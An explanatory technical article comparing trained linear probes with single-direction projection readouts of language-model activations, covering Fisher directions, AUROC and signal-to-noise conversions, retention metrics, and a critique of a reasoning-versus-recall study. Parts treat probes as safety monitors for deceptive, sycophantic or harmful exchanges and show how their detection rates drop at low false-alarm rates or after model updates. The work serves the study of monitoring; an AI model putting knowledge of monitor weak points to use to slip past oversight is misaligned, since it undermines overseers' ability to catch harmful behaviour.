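# Linear probes and low-dimensional projections: how much of a language model's readable signal survives the reduction

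## What a linear probe and a projection each compute

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that a linear classifier could separate classes more easily in deeper layers. Researchers now train probes on language models, partly as monitors. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that a probe can flag a deceptive or high-stakes exchange with a fraction of the compute that a second model would need to read the text.

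A projection readout takes even less computation. The researcher chooses one direction in activation space beforehand, and an activation's score is how far it lies along that direction. For a yes-or-no question, a trained linear probe also reduces each activation to a single number, so comparing the two methods is not a matter of thousands of dimensions against one. They differ in how the researcher finds the direction and which data they use to find it.

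### From text to a labelled vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. The length of this vector, d, is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, the open model that Bajwa and Poesio study. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, records the vector that one layer outputs and the next takes as input.

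The labels usually come from constructed examples. Braun's are multiple-choice questions about behaviours; one of them offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat twice on each question, once with the letter of the impatient answer already in place and once with the letter of the patient one, and took the activation at that letter from layer 13. With 250 questions per behaviour this gives 250 positive and 250 negative vectors. In other designs the evidence is spread over a whole reply, and the experimenter has to decide between scoring the last token alone and averaging over all of them. (For a linear score it makes no difference whether one averages the activations first or the scores afterwards.)

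A flat boundary can almost always separate 500 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random, because there are fewer points than dimensions. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real signal, so researchers test it on examples held out from the fitting. Bajwa and Poesio train on 80 per cent of their examples and hold out the other 20 per cent, but they base their conclusions mainly on separate datasets, because a probe can pass the held-out test by detecting a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour in one dataset.

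### Fitting and scoring the probe

The usual probe is logistic regression. It gives each activation x a probability of belonging to the positive class:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a vector of d weights, w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss plus an L2 regularisation penalty, λ‖w‖². The loss grows as the probability the probe assigns to the correct label falls, and the penalty is λ times the squared length of w.

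The penalty affects the direction of w as well as its length. Without a penalty, longer weights always lower the loss on separable data, so w grows without limit while its direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth*. This separator is the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, and those few examples alone determine it. A very large penalty keeps w close to zero, so every example gets nearly the same probability and the loss pushes w in the direction from the average negative activation to the average positive one. In that limit, the trained probe has the same direction as the difference of means, the most common projection readout. Probes used in practice fall somewhere between these extremes.

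Bajwa and Poesio set λ to 10, after rescaling every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance. The probe is still a direction in the original activation space, because dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate gives an equivalent weight vector for the original activations. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) makes this conversion before comparing directions. It also notes that the rescaling still affects the result, because the penalty was applied to the rescaled weights and so influenced which direction the probe learned.

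Most comparisons judge the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy because it depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy requires a threshold, and no threshold carries over between methods because logistic regression scores centre on zero, while raw projections onto a difference of means do not.

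### The probe is a projection too

A trained probe's output p(x) ranks activations in the same order as w·x, because σ always increases and b is the same for every example. Since w·x is the inner product of the activation with one fixed direction, it is also what a projection readout computes. The probe and the projection onto w therefore have identical AUROC. The d weights together specify this single direction, rather than providing d separate readings of the activation. The probe gives the same score to any two activations that differ only by a vector perpendicular to w, however far apart they are.

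Bajwa and Poesio write that their two estimators, difference of means and logistic regression, "differ only in how the direction is computed". *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses those two and a linear support vector machine, and gives all three the same scoring function. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), on how models rank competing instructions, also presents its three probes as methods for finding a direction.

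A two-class linear probe separates the classes along a single direction, its weight vector. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) frames its key comparison as "one direction vs. full 1024-D probe" and argues that if the difference of means matches the probe, a single direction describes the separation between the two groups of tasks well. That is true, but a single direction describes what the probe has found even when the difference of means doesn't match it. The paper also uses the probe's normalised weight vector as a second one-dimensional score, which must rank the same test examples just as the probe does. If the difference of means falls short of the probe, it is a worse direction for the task than the weight vector, but this is not evidence that the signal occupies more than one dimension.

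A difference of means requires only two averages, while a probe fits d weights and can exploit finer structure in the training set, including accidental structure. This can make the probe's direction less stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* divided the topics in its data into halves twenty times, estimated a direction from each half, and measured how well the two agreed. For English text read at the last token, in the smaller of two models, agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for the probe. In Yoruba neither was stable (0.11 and −0.02). The study used one regularisation strength and did not search for the layers where the probe is most stable, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings. The source of the labels also matters. One direction may be estimated from labelled examples of the task being tested, another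 from a different dataset, and a third without labels. A comparison that ignores this attributes the effect of the labels to the geometry.

A linear probe with more than two classes can use more than one dimension of the activation. A classifier for C classes computes C scores, z = Wx + b, with one row of W per class. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses probes of this kind. Adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend on at most C − 1 dimensions of the activation, or one dimension when there are two classes.

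Nonlinear classifiers can also combine more than one direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, alongside three linear probes. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses a classic example where this extra power is necessary. Four clumps of points sit on the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. Both classes have the same mean and the same symmetry around it, so every projection has an AUROC of 0.5, yet a curved boundary separates the classes easily. A probe with learned attention, one of the variants that Bajwa and Poesio train, also departs from the simple picture by adding a second trained vector that sets how much each token of the text counts.

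A subspace readout restricts the probe to k chosen directions, where k is much smaller than the activation dimension d. If the classifier on top is linear, it still computes one number per activation, but the weight vector w must be a linear combination of those k directions. With k = 1, only the sign and the threshold are left to fit.

### Signal, noise and the best direction

Since every two-class linear readout amounts to a direction, one formula can grade them all. Let δ be the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, and let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, averaged over the two classes. Its diagonal entries give the scatter of each coordinate among examples with the same label, and its other entries show which coordinates scatter together. Along a direction w the class means lie w·δ apart, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. The signal-to-noise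 ratio is the gap divided by the standard deviation:

SNR(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Lengthening w doesn't change this ratio, because the gap and the noise grow by the same factor. Braun calls the ratio's absolute value the discriminability index, or d′.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, set out the textbook step from here to AUROC. Suppose the scores in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Draw one positive and one negative example independently and subtract their scores. The result is again Gaussian, with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, since the two variances add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which gives

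AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An SNR of 0 gives 0.5, an SNR of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. The curve flattens towards the top, which is one reason why the share of performance that a cheap readout "keeps" depends on the scale.

The formula assumes only that the one-dimensional scores are Gaussian, a much milder condition than Gaussian activations. Ying and colleagues checked this assumption on three models and 24 datasets. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness, stayed within ±0.5 in 73 per cent of cases, and kurtosis, which measures the weight of the tails, stayed within ±1 in 79 per cent. Most of the notably heavy tails came from one dataset on sycophantic lying. The formula is therefore a fair approximation for most probes, but it can fail when the scores have heavy tails.

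Which direction has the highest SNR? Rescale the space so that the within-class noise has the same size in every direction, by writing u = Σ^½w and q = Σ^−½δ. The SNR becomes u·q/‖u‖, and this is largest when u points the same way as q. Translated back, the best direction and its SNR are

w = Σ⁻¹δ, with SNR = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This is the Fisher direction, named after Ronald Fisher, who published the method in 1936. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the difference of means, δ, towards less noisy directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that the Fisher direction and the difference of means coincide if and only if δ is an eigenvector of the within-class scatter Σ, that is, when multiplying δ by Σ only changes its length. The simplest case is noise of equal size in all directions.

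Under one further assumption the Fisher score is the best that any classifier can do, linear or not. Let the activations in both classes be Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and with means μ₁ and μ₀. The evidence that an activation x provides about its label is the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities at x. Each log density contains the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and because the covariances are equal these terms cancel. What remains is

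log [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] = δᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

If two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, their log-odds depend on x only through its projection onto the Fisher direction. This projection, the Fisher score, is a sufficient statistic, so once it is known, the other d − 1 dimensions add no information about the label. If the covariances differ, the log-odds also contain a quadratic term in x, and a nonlinear classifier may do better than a linear one.

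The same calculation connects the Fisher direction to logistic regression. When the classes are equally common, applying σ to the log ratio gives the true probability of the positive label, which has the form σ(w·x + b) with w = Σ⁻¹δ. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression therefore finds the Fisher direction when the covariances are equal and the data are infinite. With finite data, Ying and colleagues find the two directions nearly interchangeable. They predict a probe's AUROC on a new dataset from its similarity to a reference direction fitted on that dataset. For truthfulness data in Llama-3.3-70B, the prediction accounted for 98.0 per cent of the variation with a logistic reference and 98.7 per cent with a Fisher one. On general language benchmarks, the figures were 93.6 per cent for logistic and 98.2 per cent for Fisher. All this assumes a usable estimate of Σ, which is hard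 to get from a few hundred examples.

### A worked example in two coordinates

An example with two coordinates shows how much worse the difference of means can perform. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in coordinate x₁ and are equal in x₂, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have unit variance, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

The difference-of-means direction uses only x₁. The gap between the class means is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the SNR is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76. The Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.8), so its score is x₁ − 0.8x₂. The gap is still 1, because x₂ has the same mean in both classes, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6. The SNR therefore rises to 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88.

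On its own, x₂ is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. It helps when combined with x₁ because the two share noise. When x₂ is high, x₁ is probably high for reasons unrelated to the label, and subtracting part of x₂ removes that excess. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case, in which x₁ is the signal plus a disturbance and x₂ is the disturbance alone. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ then recovers the signal perfectly, even though x₁ alone is noisy and x₂ alone is useless. Guyon and Elisseeff make much the same point about filtering out variables one at a time. Braun gives a similar example with positive and negative activations, where the classes overlap considerably along the difference of means but a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

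The loss depends on the direction of δ relative to the noise. In the example, the noise has variance 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), and δ lies midway between the two. The difference of means then reaches 60 per cent of the attainable SNR, and no other direction of δ would give a larger loss for this covariance. If δ pointed along either diagonal, it would be an eigenvector of Σ and the loss would be zero.

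The Fisher direction gives x₂ a weight of −0.8 to correct for noise, even though x₂ has nothing to do with the label. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses the same two-variable model to warn that explanation methods will count such a coordinate as important. Multiplying the Fisher direction by Σ undoes the correction and returns the difference of means, δ, which shows where the classes differ and has a zero for x₂.

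The correction also ties the readout to the noise of one dataset. Suppose a researcher fits both directions where the correlation is 0.8 and then applies them to new data with the same δ but another correlation. The formulas above give these AUROCs:

| Direction | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Fisher direction from the original data, (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

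The fitted correction helps only while the correlation stays above 0.4. Below that, subtracting x₂ adds more noise than it removes, so the uncorrected direction works better. Following this logic, Marks and Tegmark apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only when the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, and otherwise use the plain difference of means.

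## What "retains 90 per cent of the performance" can mean

In an invented example, a projection readout has an AUROC of 0.85 and a trained probe has 0.95 on the same test examples. The raw ratio, 0.85/0.95, is 89 per cent, so one could fairly report that the projection retains about 90 per cent of the probe's performance. On other commonly used scales, the same two scores give figures between 39 and 78 per cent.

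### One pair on several scales

Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, so chance-corrected retention subtracts 0.5 from both 0.85 and 0.95, which gives 0.35/0.45, or 78 per cent. Counting pairs gives the same result. Out of 100 pairs of one positive and one negative example, the probe ranks 95 correctly and 5 wrongly, a net score of 90. The projection ranks 85 correctly and 15 wrongly, a net score of 70, and 70/90 is also 78 per cent. The projection makes three times as many ranking errors as the probe.

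To move to the signal-to-noise ratio, turn the formula AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2) around:

SNR = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.036, so the projection has an SNR of 1.47. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the probe has an SNR of 2.33. The projection's SNR is therefore 63 per cent of the probe's, and its squared SNR is 40 per cent of the probe's.

The last scale is the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1 per cent false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of positives that score above a threshold that only 1 per cent of negatives pass. When the negatives' scores are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 2.33. If the positives have the same spread, their mean is the SNR, and the share above the threshold is Φ(SNR − 2.33). That share is 0.195 for the projection and 0.50 for the probe.

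| Scale | Projection | Probe | Retained | AUROC needed to retain 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.95 | 89% | 0.855 |
| AUROC above chance | 0.35 | 0.45 | 78% | 0.905 |
| SNR | 1.47 | 2.33 | 63% | 0.931 |
| SNR squared | 2.15 | 5.41 | 40% | 0.941 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.195 | 0.50 | 39% | 0.940 |

The SNR rows assume Gaussian scores, and the TPR row also assumes that both classes have the same variance.

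### What each scale is good for

The AUROC scales measure ranking, so they suit someone who sorts transcripts and reads from the top until time runs out. The chance-corrected version is the better of the two, for reasons given below.

A monitor is only usable if it raises few false alarms. At a 1 per cent false positive rate (FPR), one that reads a million harmless exchanges raises 10,000 of them. AUROC averages over all FPRs, most of which are too high to use in practice. The share of the probe's true positive rate (TPR) that the projection retains depends heavily on the FPR allowed. At 10 per cent FPR, the projection catches 0.57 of the positives and the probe 0.85, so 67 per cent survives. At 0.1 per cent FPR, they catch 0.05 and 0.22, so only 23 per cent survives. Small differences in AUROC can also accompany larger differences in TPR in real data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable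 Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares two directions that differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by 0.09 in TPR at 1 per cent FPR.

The squared SNR measures the evidence in each example. Suppose a monitor can average the scores of n independent examples that share a label. Averaging leaves the gap between the class means alone and divides the noise by √n, so the SNR grows by √n. The projection catches up with a single reading by the probe when 1.47√n = 2.33, or n = 2.5, and 1/2.5 is the 40 per cent in the table. (The tokens of one reply are not independent examples, so averaging over them usually gains less.)

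Researchers on human perception call this squared ratio efficiency. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* interprets it as the fraction of task-relevant information that an observer accesses, and *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* uses the same formula. *Five dichotomies in the psychophysics of ensemble perception* expresses efficiency as the number of items an ideal observer would need to match a person's precision, divided by the number available. All three papers compare people with an ideal observer, which performs as well as the task allows. A trained probe may fall short of that ideal, so a projection can outperform it and "retain" more than 100 per cent.

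In the rescaled space used to derive the Fisher direction, the plain ratio of a readout's SNR to the Fisher direction's SNR is the cosine of the angle between the readout and the Fisher direction. Ying and colleagues also derive this identity. If the probe in the example had found the Fisher direction, a ratio of 63 per cent would put the projection 51 degrees away from it.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports retention on this scale as the "share kept". The study trains a probe for harmful requests on one model and applies it unchanged to a successor, a version of that model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger one. On the successor of Llama-3.1-8B, the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.897, and a probe trained on the successor itself reached 0.930. The raw ratio is 96 per cent, but the share kept was 88 per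 cent, with a nominal margin of 19 points either way. The 88 per cent is a mean over eight held-out groups of prompts, and converting the two mean AUROCs instead gives 86 per cent.

### When the scores are not Gaussian with equal variance

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, set out the formulas for Gaussian classes with different spreads. Let σ be the negatives' standard deviation divided by the positives', and μ the gap between the means divided by the positives' standard deviation. Then

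AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), and TPR at false positive rate p = Φ(μ + σΦ⁻¹(p))

If the positives are twice as spread out as the negatives, σ = 0.5. An AUROC of 0.85 then requires μ = 1.036 × √1.25 = 1.16, and the TPR at 1% FPR is Φ(1.16 − 0.5 × 2.33) = 0.50, up from 0.195. The next table repeats this calculation for other distribution shapes, with the two AUROCs held fixed. Its last row uses the logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian.

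| Scores within each class | Projection's TPR (AUROC 0.85) | Probe's TPR (AUROC 0.95) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal spread | 0.195 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Gaussian, positives twice as spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 | 66% |
| Gaussian, negatives twice as spread out | 0.01 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Logistic, equal spread | 0.11 | 0.40 | 28% |

In the third row, the projection detects 1 per cent of positives at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The negatives are so spread out that they fill the top of the ranking, which the AUROC of 0.85 does not show.

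The SNR is much less sensitive. Unequal spreads don't affect its relation to AUROC if the scores are Gaussian and the formula uses the average of the two class variances. With logistic scores, the SNR ratio falls only from 63 to 61 per cent.

The two readouts' score distributions may also differ in shape. A projection from the second row, with an AUROC of 0.85, would have the same TPR of 0.50 as a probe from the first row, with an AUROC of 0.95. Comparing readouts at low false-alarm rates therefore requires measuring the TPR directly, with many negatives. With only 100, the threshold for a 1 per cent FPR depends on a single example's score.

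### Where the ratios break down

Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, so by the ratio of raw AUROCs it retains 53 per cent of the performance of a probe at 0.95. The percentage is higher for weaker probes, at 71 per cent for a probe at 0.70. A readout that retains 90 per cent of the performance of a probe at 0.55 has an AUROC of 0.495, slightly worse than guessing. The main argument for preferring the chance-corrected and SNR ratios is that both are zero for guessing.

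Chance-corrected retention is unreliable when the probe itself is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. Suppose the projection's AUROC is 0.53 and the probe's is 0.55, which gives a retention of 60 per cent. With 100 examples per class, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about 0.04. If the probe's AUROC were one standard error lower, at 0.51, the retention would be 300 per cent, and if it were one standard error higher, at 0.59, the retention would be 33 per cent. No ratio is worth reporting in this case, and the two AUROCs with their uncertainties are enough.

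At the other end, a probe can reach an AUROC of exactly 1 on a finite test set, which converts to an infinite SNR, so the AUROC needs a cap. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) limits it to 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the size of the smaller class. A probe that ranks everything correctly then gets an SNR of 3.64 on 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 on 748 pairs. A projection with an AUROC of 0.95 would retain 64 per cent of the first figure and 51 per cent of the second, although only the number of test examples has changed. If both readouts reach the cap, retention is 100 per cent by construction, even though a harder test might have shown a difference between them.

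### Three claims in one word

Even with the scale settled, "retains" can mean three things. It can mean equal performance, where the two readouts score the same on some measure. It can mean equal information, where the rest of the activation adds nothing about the label once the projection's score is known, so P(label | activation) = P(label | score). Or it can mean agreement, where both readouts get the same examples right and the same ones wrong.

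Equal performance does not imply equal information. If two coordinates have independent noise and each has an SNR of 1, a readout of either one has an AUROC of 0.76. Their sum has an SNR of 2/√2 = 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84, so neither readout contained all the information. Two scores can also carry the same information and perform differently. Reversing the sign of a score with an AUROC of 0.95 lowers the AUROC to 0.05 but loses no information.

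The next table shows two readouts that perform equally well but flag different examples. It has three positive and three negative examples, and a readout flags any example it scores above 3.5.

| Example | Label | Projection's score | Probe's score | Which readout is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 6 | 2 | probe |
| B | positive | 5 | 6 | neither |
| C | positive | 2 | 5 | projection |
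| D | negative | 4 | 3 | projection |
| E | negative | 3 | 4 | probe |
| F | negative | 1 | 1 | neither |

Each readout ranks seven of the nine positive–negative pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.78, and classifies four of the six examples correctly, but the two have no errors in common. Adding their scores raises the AUROC to 0.89 (counting ties as half), so each contains information that the other lacks.

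Error consistency puts a number on this kind of disagreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied it to image classifiers and people, and Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, worked out how noisy it is. The measure is Cohen's κ, computed on whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

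In the table, both readouts are right on B and F, and they are never both wrong, so the observed agreement is 2/6. The expected agreement, which is what two independent classifiers with the same accuracies would show, is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. This gives κ = −0.5. It would be 1 if the errors were identical and 0 if they were independent. Klein and colleagues show that, for equally accurate classifiers, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap.

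Plain percentage agreement is a poor substitute for κ. Two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate agree on at least 80 per cent of examples, even if they never err on the same one, in which case κ is −0.11. But κ also has a weakness near perfect accuracy. If only one classifier makes errors, κ is 0 regardless of how many it makes, and if neither makes any, κ is undefined. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 examples.

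Within a class, the correlation between any linear readout's score and the Fisher score equals the ratio of the readout's SNR to the Fisher direction's, which is the highest any linear readout can reach. A projection that matches the Fisher direction's SNR must therefore produce the same scores, up to shift and scale, and make the same errors. Two readouts with equal SNRs below that optimum can produce different scores and make different errors, and a probe fitted to a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions is usually below it.

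### Measuring the information itself

Mutual information is the textbook measure for the second claim. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, from seeing the score:

I(score; label) = H(label) − H(label | score)

H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variance, the projection with an AUROC of 0.85 gives 0.31 bits and the probe gives 0.59, so the projection retains 52 per cent. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on an activation can increase its mutual information with the label. A projection therefore has at most as much information about the label as the full activation, and has the same amount exactly when the label is independent of the activation given the score.

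This ideal measure has two practical drawbacks. First, mutual information is easy to estimate for a single score but hard to estimate for the full activation, which has thousands of dimensions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, note that one popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the quantity it estimates. Second, mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message carries as much mutual information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could break the code. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of a table that assigns every sentence its own integer. That integer has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language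 model's representation does.

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a chosen family V of predictors, for example all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest expected log loss that any member of V achieves when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest loss without any input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity equals mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues also prove bounds on the estimation error, which for typical families shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

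For a linear probe and a projection, usable information is the drop in cross-entropy that each achieves on held-out data. This takes little compute, but the result holds only for the family V, so a logistic family misses anything that needs a curved boundary. Log loss, unlike AUROC, also depends on calibrated probabilities, so even a direction fixed without labels needs some labelled examples to fit a slope and an intercept. The definition refers to the best member of V, but a probe trained on too little data falls short of it, which makes the estimate for the full activation too low and the projection's retention too high.

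Hewitt and colleagues add a direct test of whether a representation contributes anything beyond a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtract the first result from the second. The answer can differ from the one obtained by probing the baseline and the representation separately and subtracting. With separate probes, the top layer of ELMo, an older language model, had 0.16 bits more information about parts of speech than the bare word embeddings. With the joint probe, the layer added 0.20 bits to what the embeddings provided. The second figure is higher because the layer had also lost some of the information in the embeddings.

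A projection's score is a linear function of the full activation, so appending it to the activation gives a linear probe no new information, and the joint test reduces to the simple difference. The joint test is more useful for comparing two finished readouts. One can fit a logistic regression on the projection's score alone and another on the projection's and probe's scores together, then compare their held-out losses. If adding the probe's score lowers the loss, it contains information that the projection's score lacks, even when their AUROCs are equal.

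## Reasoning and factual recall: a tie at perfect scores

Hong et al. (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction in a model's activations distinguishes reasoning tasks from memory-intensive ones, and that manipulating it changes how well the model reasons. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Shaheen Nabi compared single directions with a full trained probe on a similar contrast. The single directions and the probe all reached an AUROC of 1.00, so the single directions retained 100 per cent of the probe's performance on any scale. The tie is real, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one Nabi draws.

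### The prompts and the scores

Nabi's first dataset contrasted maths problems from MATH-500 with short factual questions from PopQA. The maths problems were much longer, and a classifier given only the number of tokens could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing each problem with a question of nearly the same length removed the length difference but left only 20 examples. Nabi then added word problems from GSM8K and trivia questions from TriviaQA, dropped duplicates, and drew 200 reasoning and 200 recall prompts with similar length distributions from the remaining 97,477 prompts.

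The model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and 1,024-dimensional activations. Nabi recorded the activation at each prompt's last token and used five-fold cross-validation, training on 320 prompts and testing on the other 80 in each fold. The table shows each activation readout at its best layer. TF-IDF is a word-count method that gives less weight to words found in many prompts.

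| Readout | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (layer 18) | 0.9975 | 1.00 |
| Probe's weight direction (layer 12) | 0.9975 | 1.00 |
| Full probe (layer 12) | 0.9975 | 1.00 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.648 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 0.488 | 0.48 |

An accuracy of 0.9975 means one error in 400 prompts.

### Does the tie rule out several directions?

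Nabi argues that if length, topic and task format each had their own direction, a probe with access to all 1,024 dimensions could combine them and beat any single projection. The probe does no better, which Nabi counts as "evidence against such a multi-directional encoding".

The weight direction can't support this argument, because it has to tie with the probe. The difference of means also combines directions. Suppose three attributes occupy perpendicular directions with independent noise, and each separates the classes with an SNR of 3. Each alone has an AUROC of 0.983. The difference of means has equal components along all three, so its SNR is 3√3 ≈ 5.2 and its AUROC is 0.9999. Since the noise is the same in every direction, the difference of means is also the Fisher direction, and no linear probe can do better. The probe and the difference of means then tie perfectly, even though three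 separate attributes distinguish the classes.

The ceiling weakens the argument further. Each test fold has 40 prompts of each kind, giving 1,600 pairs per fold and 8,000 over the five folds. If the scores are Gaussian, a readout with an SNR of 6 misranks about one pair in 90,000, so it would very probably score 1.00 here. A readout with an SNR of 12 would also score 1.00. Measured retention would then be 100 per cent, even though the weaker readout has half the SNR and a quarter of the squared SNR.

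Nabi's layer-by-layer results suggest differences that the table hides by reporting each method at its own best layer. The probe's direction reaches a perfect AUROC by about layer 12, and the difference of means only from about layer 18, so the probe is slightly ahead in between. Near layer 15 the two directions have a cosine of about 0.73, or 43 degrees apart, yet both score at or near 1.00. Nabi notes that many different directions can reach the ceiling. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence about any particular direction.

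Small AUROC losses near the ceiling can matter in practice. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes before and after the underlying model changed. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median AUROC was 0.983 before the changes and the median AUROC loss was 0.014, but the median loss in TPR at 1% FPR was 0.117.

### How much the vocabulary gives away

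Maths problems and trivia questions use different words, and word counts alone separate them with an AUROC of 0.991, so at most 0.009 of the activation readouts' AUROC could reflect anything beyond vocabulary. Nabi acknowledges this as a central limitation and claims only to have separated "the studied task groups".

Nabi concludes that the activations carry more separating information than the word counts, since every activation readout scored higher. The word-count classifier made 16 errors, against one for the activation readout. But a readout can classify those 15 extra prompts correctly without detecting reasoning. The word-count classifier has no useful weight for words absent from its 320 training prompts. A language model gives similar activations to words that occur in similar texts, so a direction learned from "gallons" can also work for "litres". The result at the first layer fits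 this explanation, since the activations there are still close to the surface wording and the difference of means already has an AUROC of about 0.992.

A better dataset would use the same facts for both kinds of prompt, so that the topic would no longer reveal the label. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes one that generates recall and reasoning prompts from the same triples of country, capital and continent. The two kinds of prompt could still differ in phrasing.

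### More dimensions than examples

The probe had 1,024 weights and was trained on 320 prompts, so it could have fitted any labels. Thomas Cover proved the general result in 1965, and Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

Take p points in N dimensions, placed so that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᵖ ways to divide them into two classes. Let C(p, N) be the number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Now add one point. Each separable division of the old points extends to at least one separable division of the new set. It extends to two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) of the divisions:

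C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

A single point can have either label, so C(1, N) = 2, and repeating the step gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

When p is no larger than N, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient and adds up to 2ᵖ⁻¹, so all 2ᵖ divisions are separable. When p is 2N, half of them are. A probe's constant b lets the boundary lie away from the origin and counts as one extra dimension. The four corners of a square lie in two dimensions, so N is 3, and a straight line can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 divisions. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different labels.

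Nabi's probe has N = 1,025, so half of the labellings would become inseparable only at 2,050 prompts.

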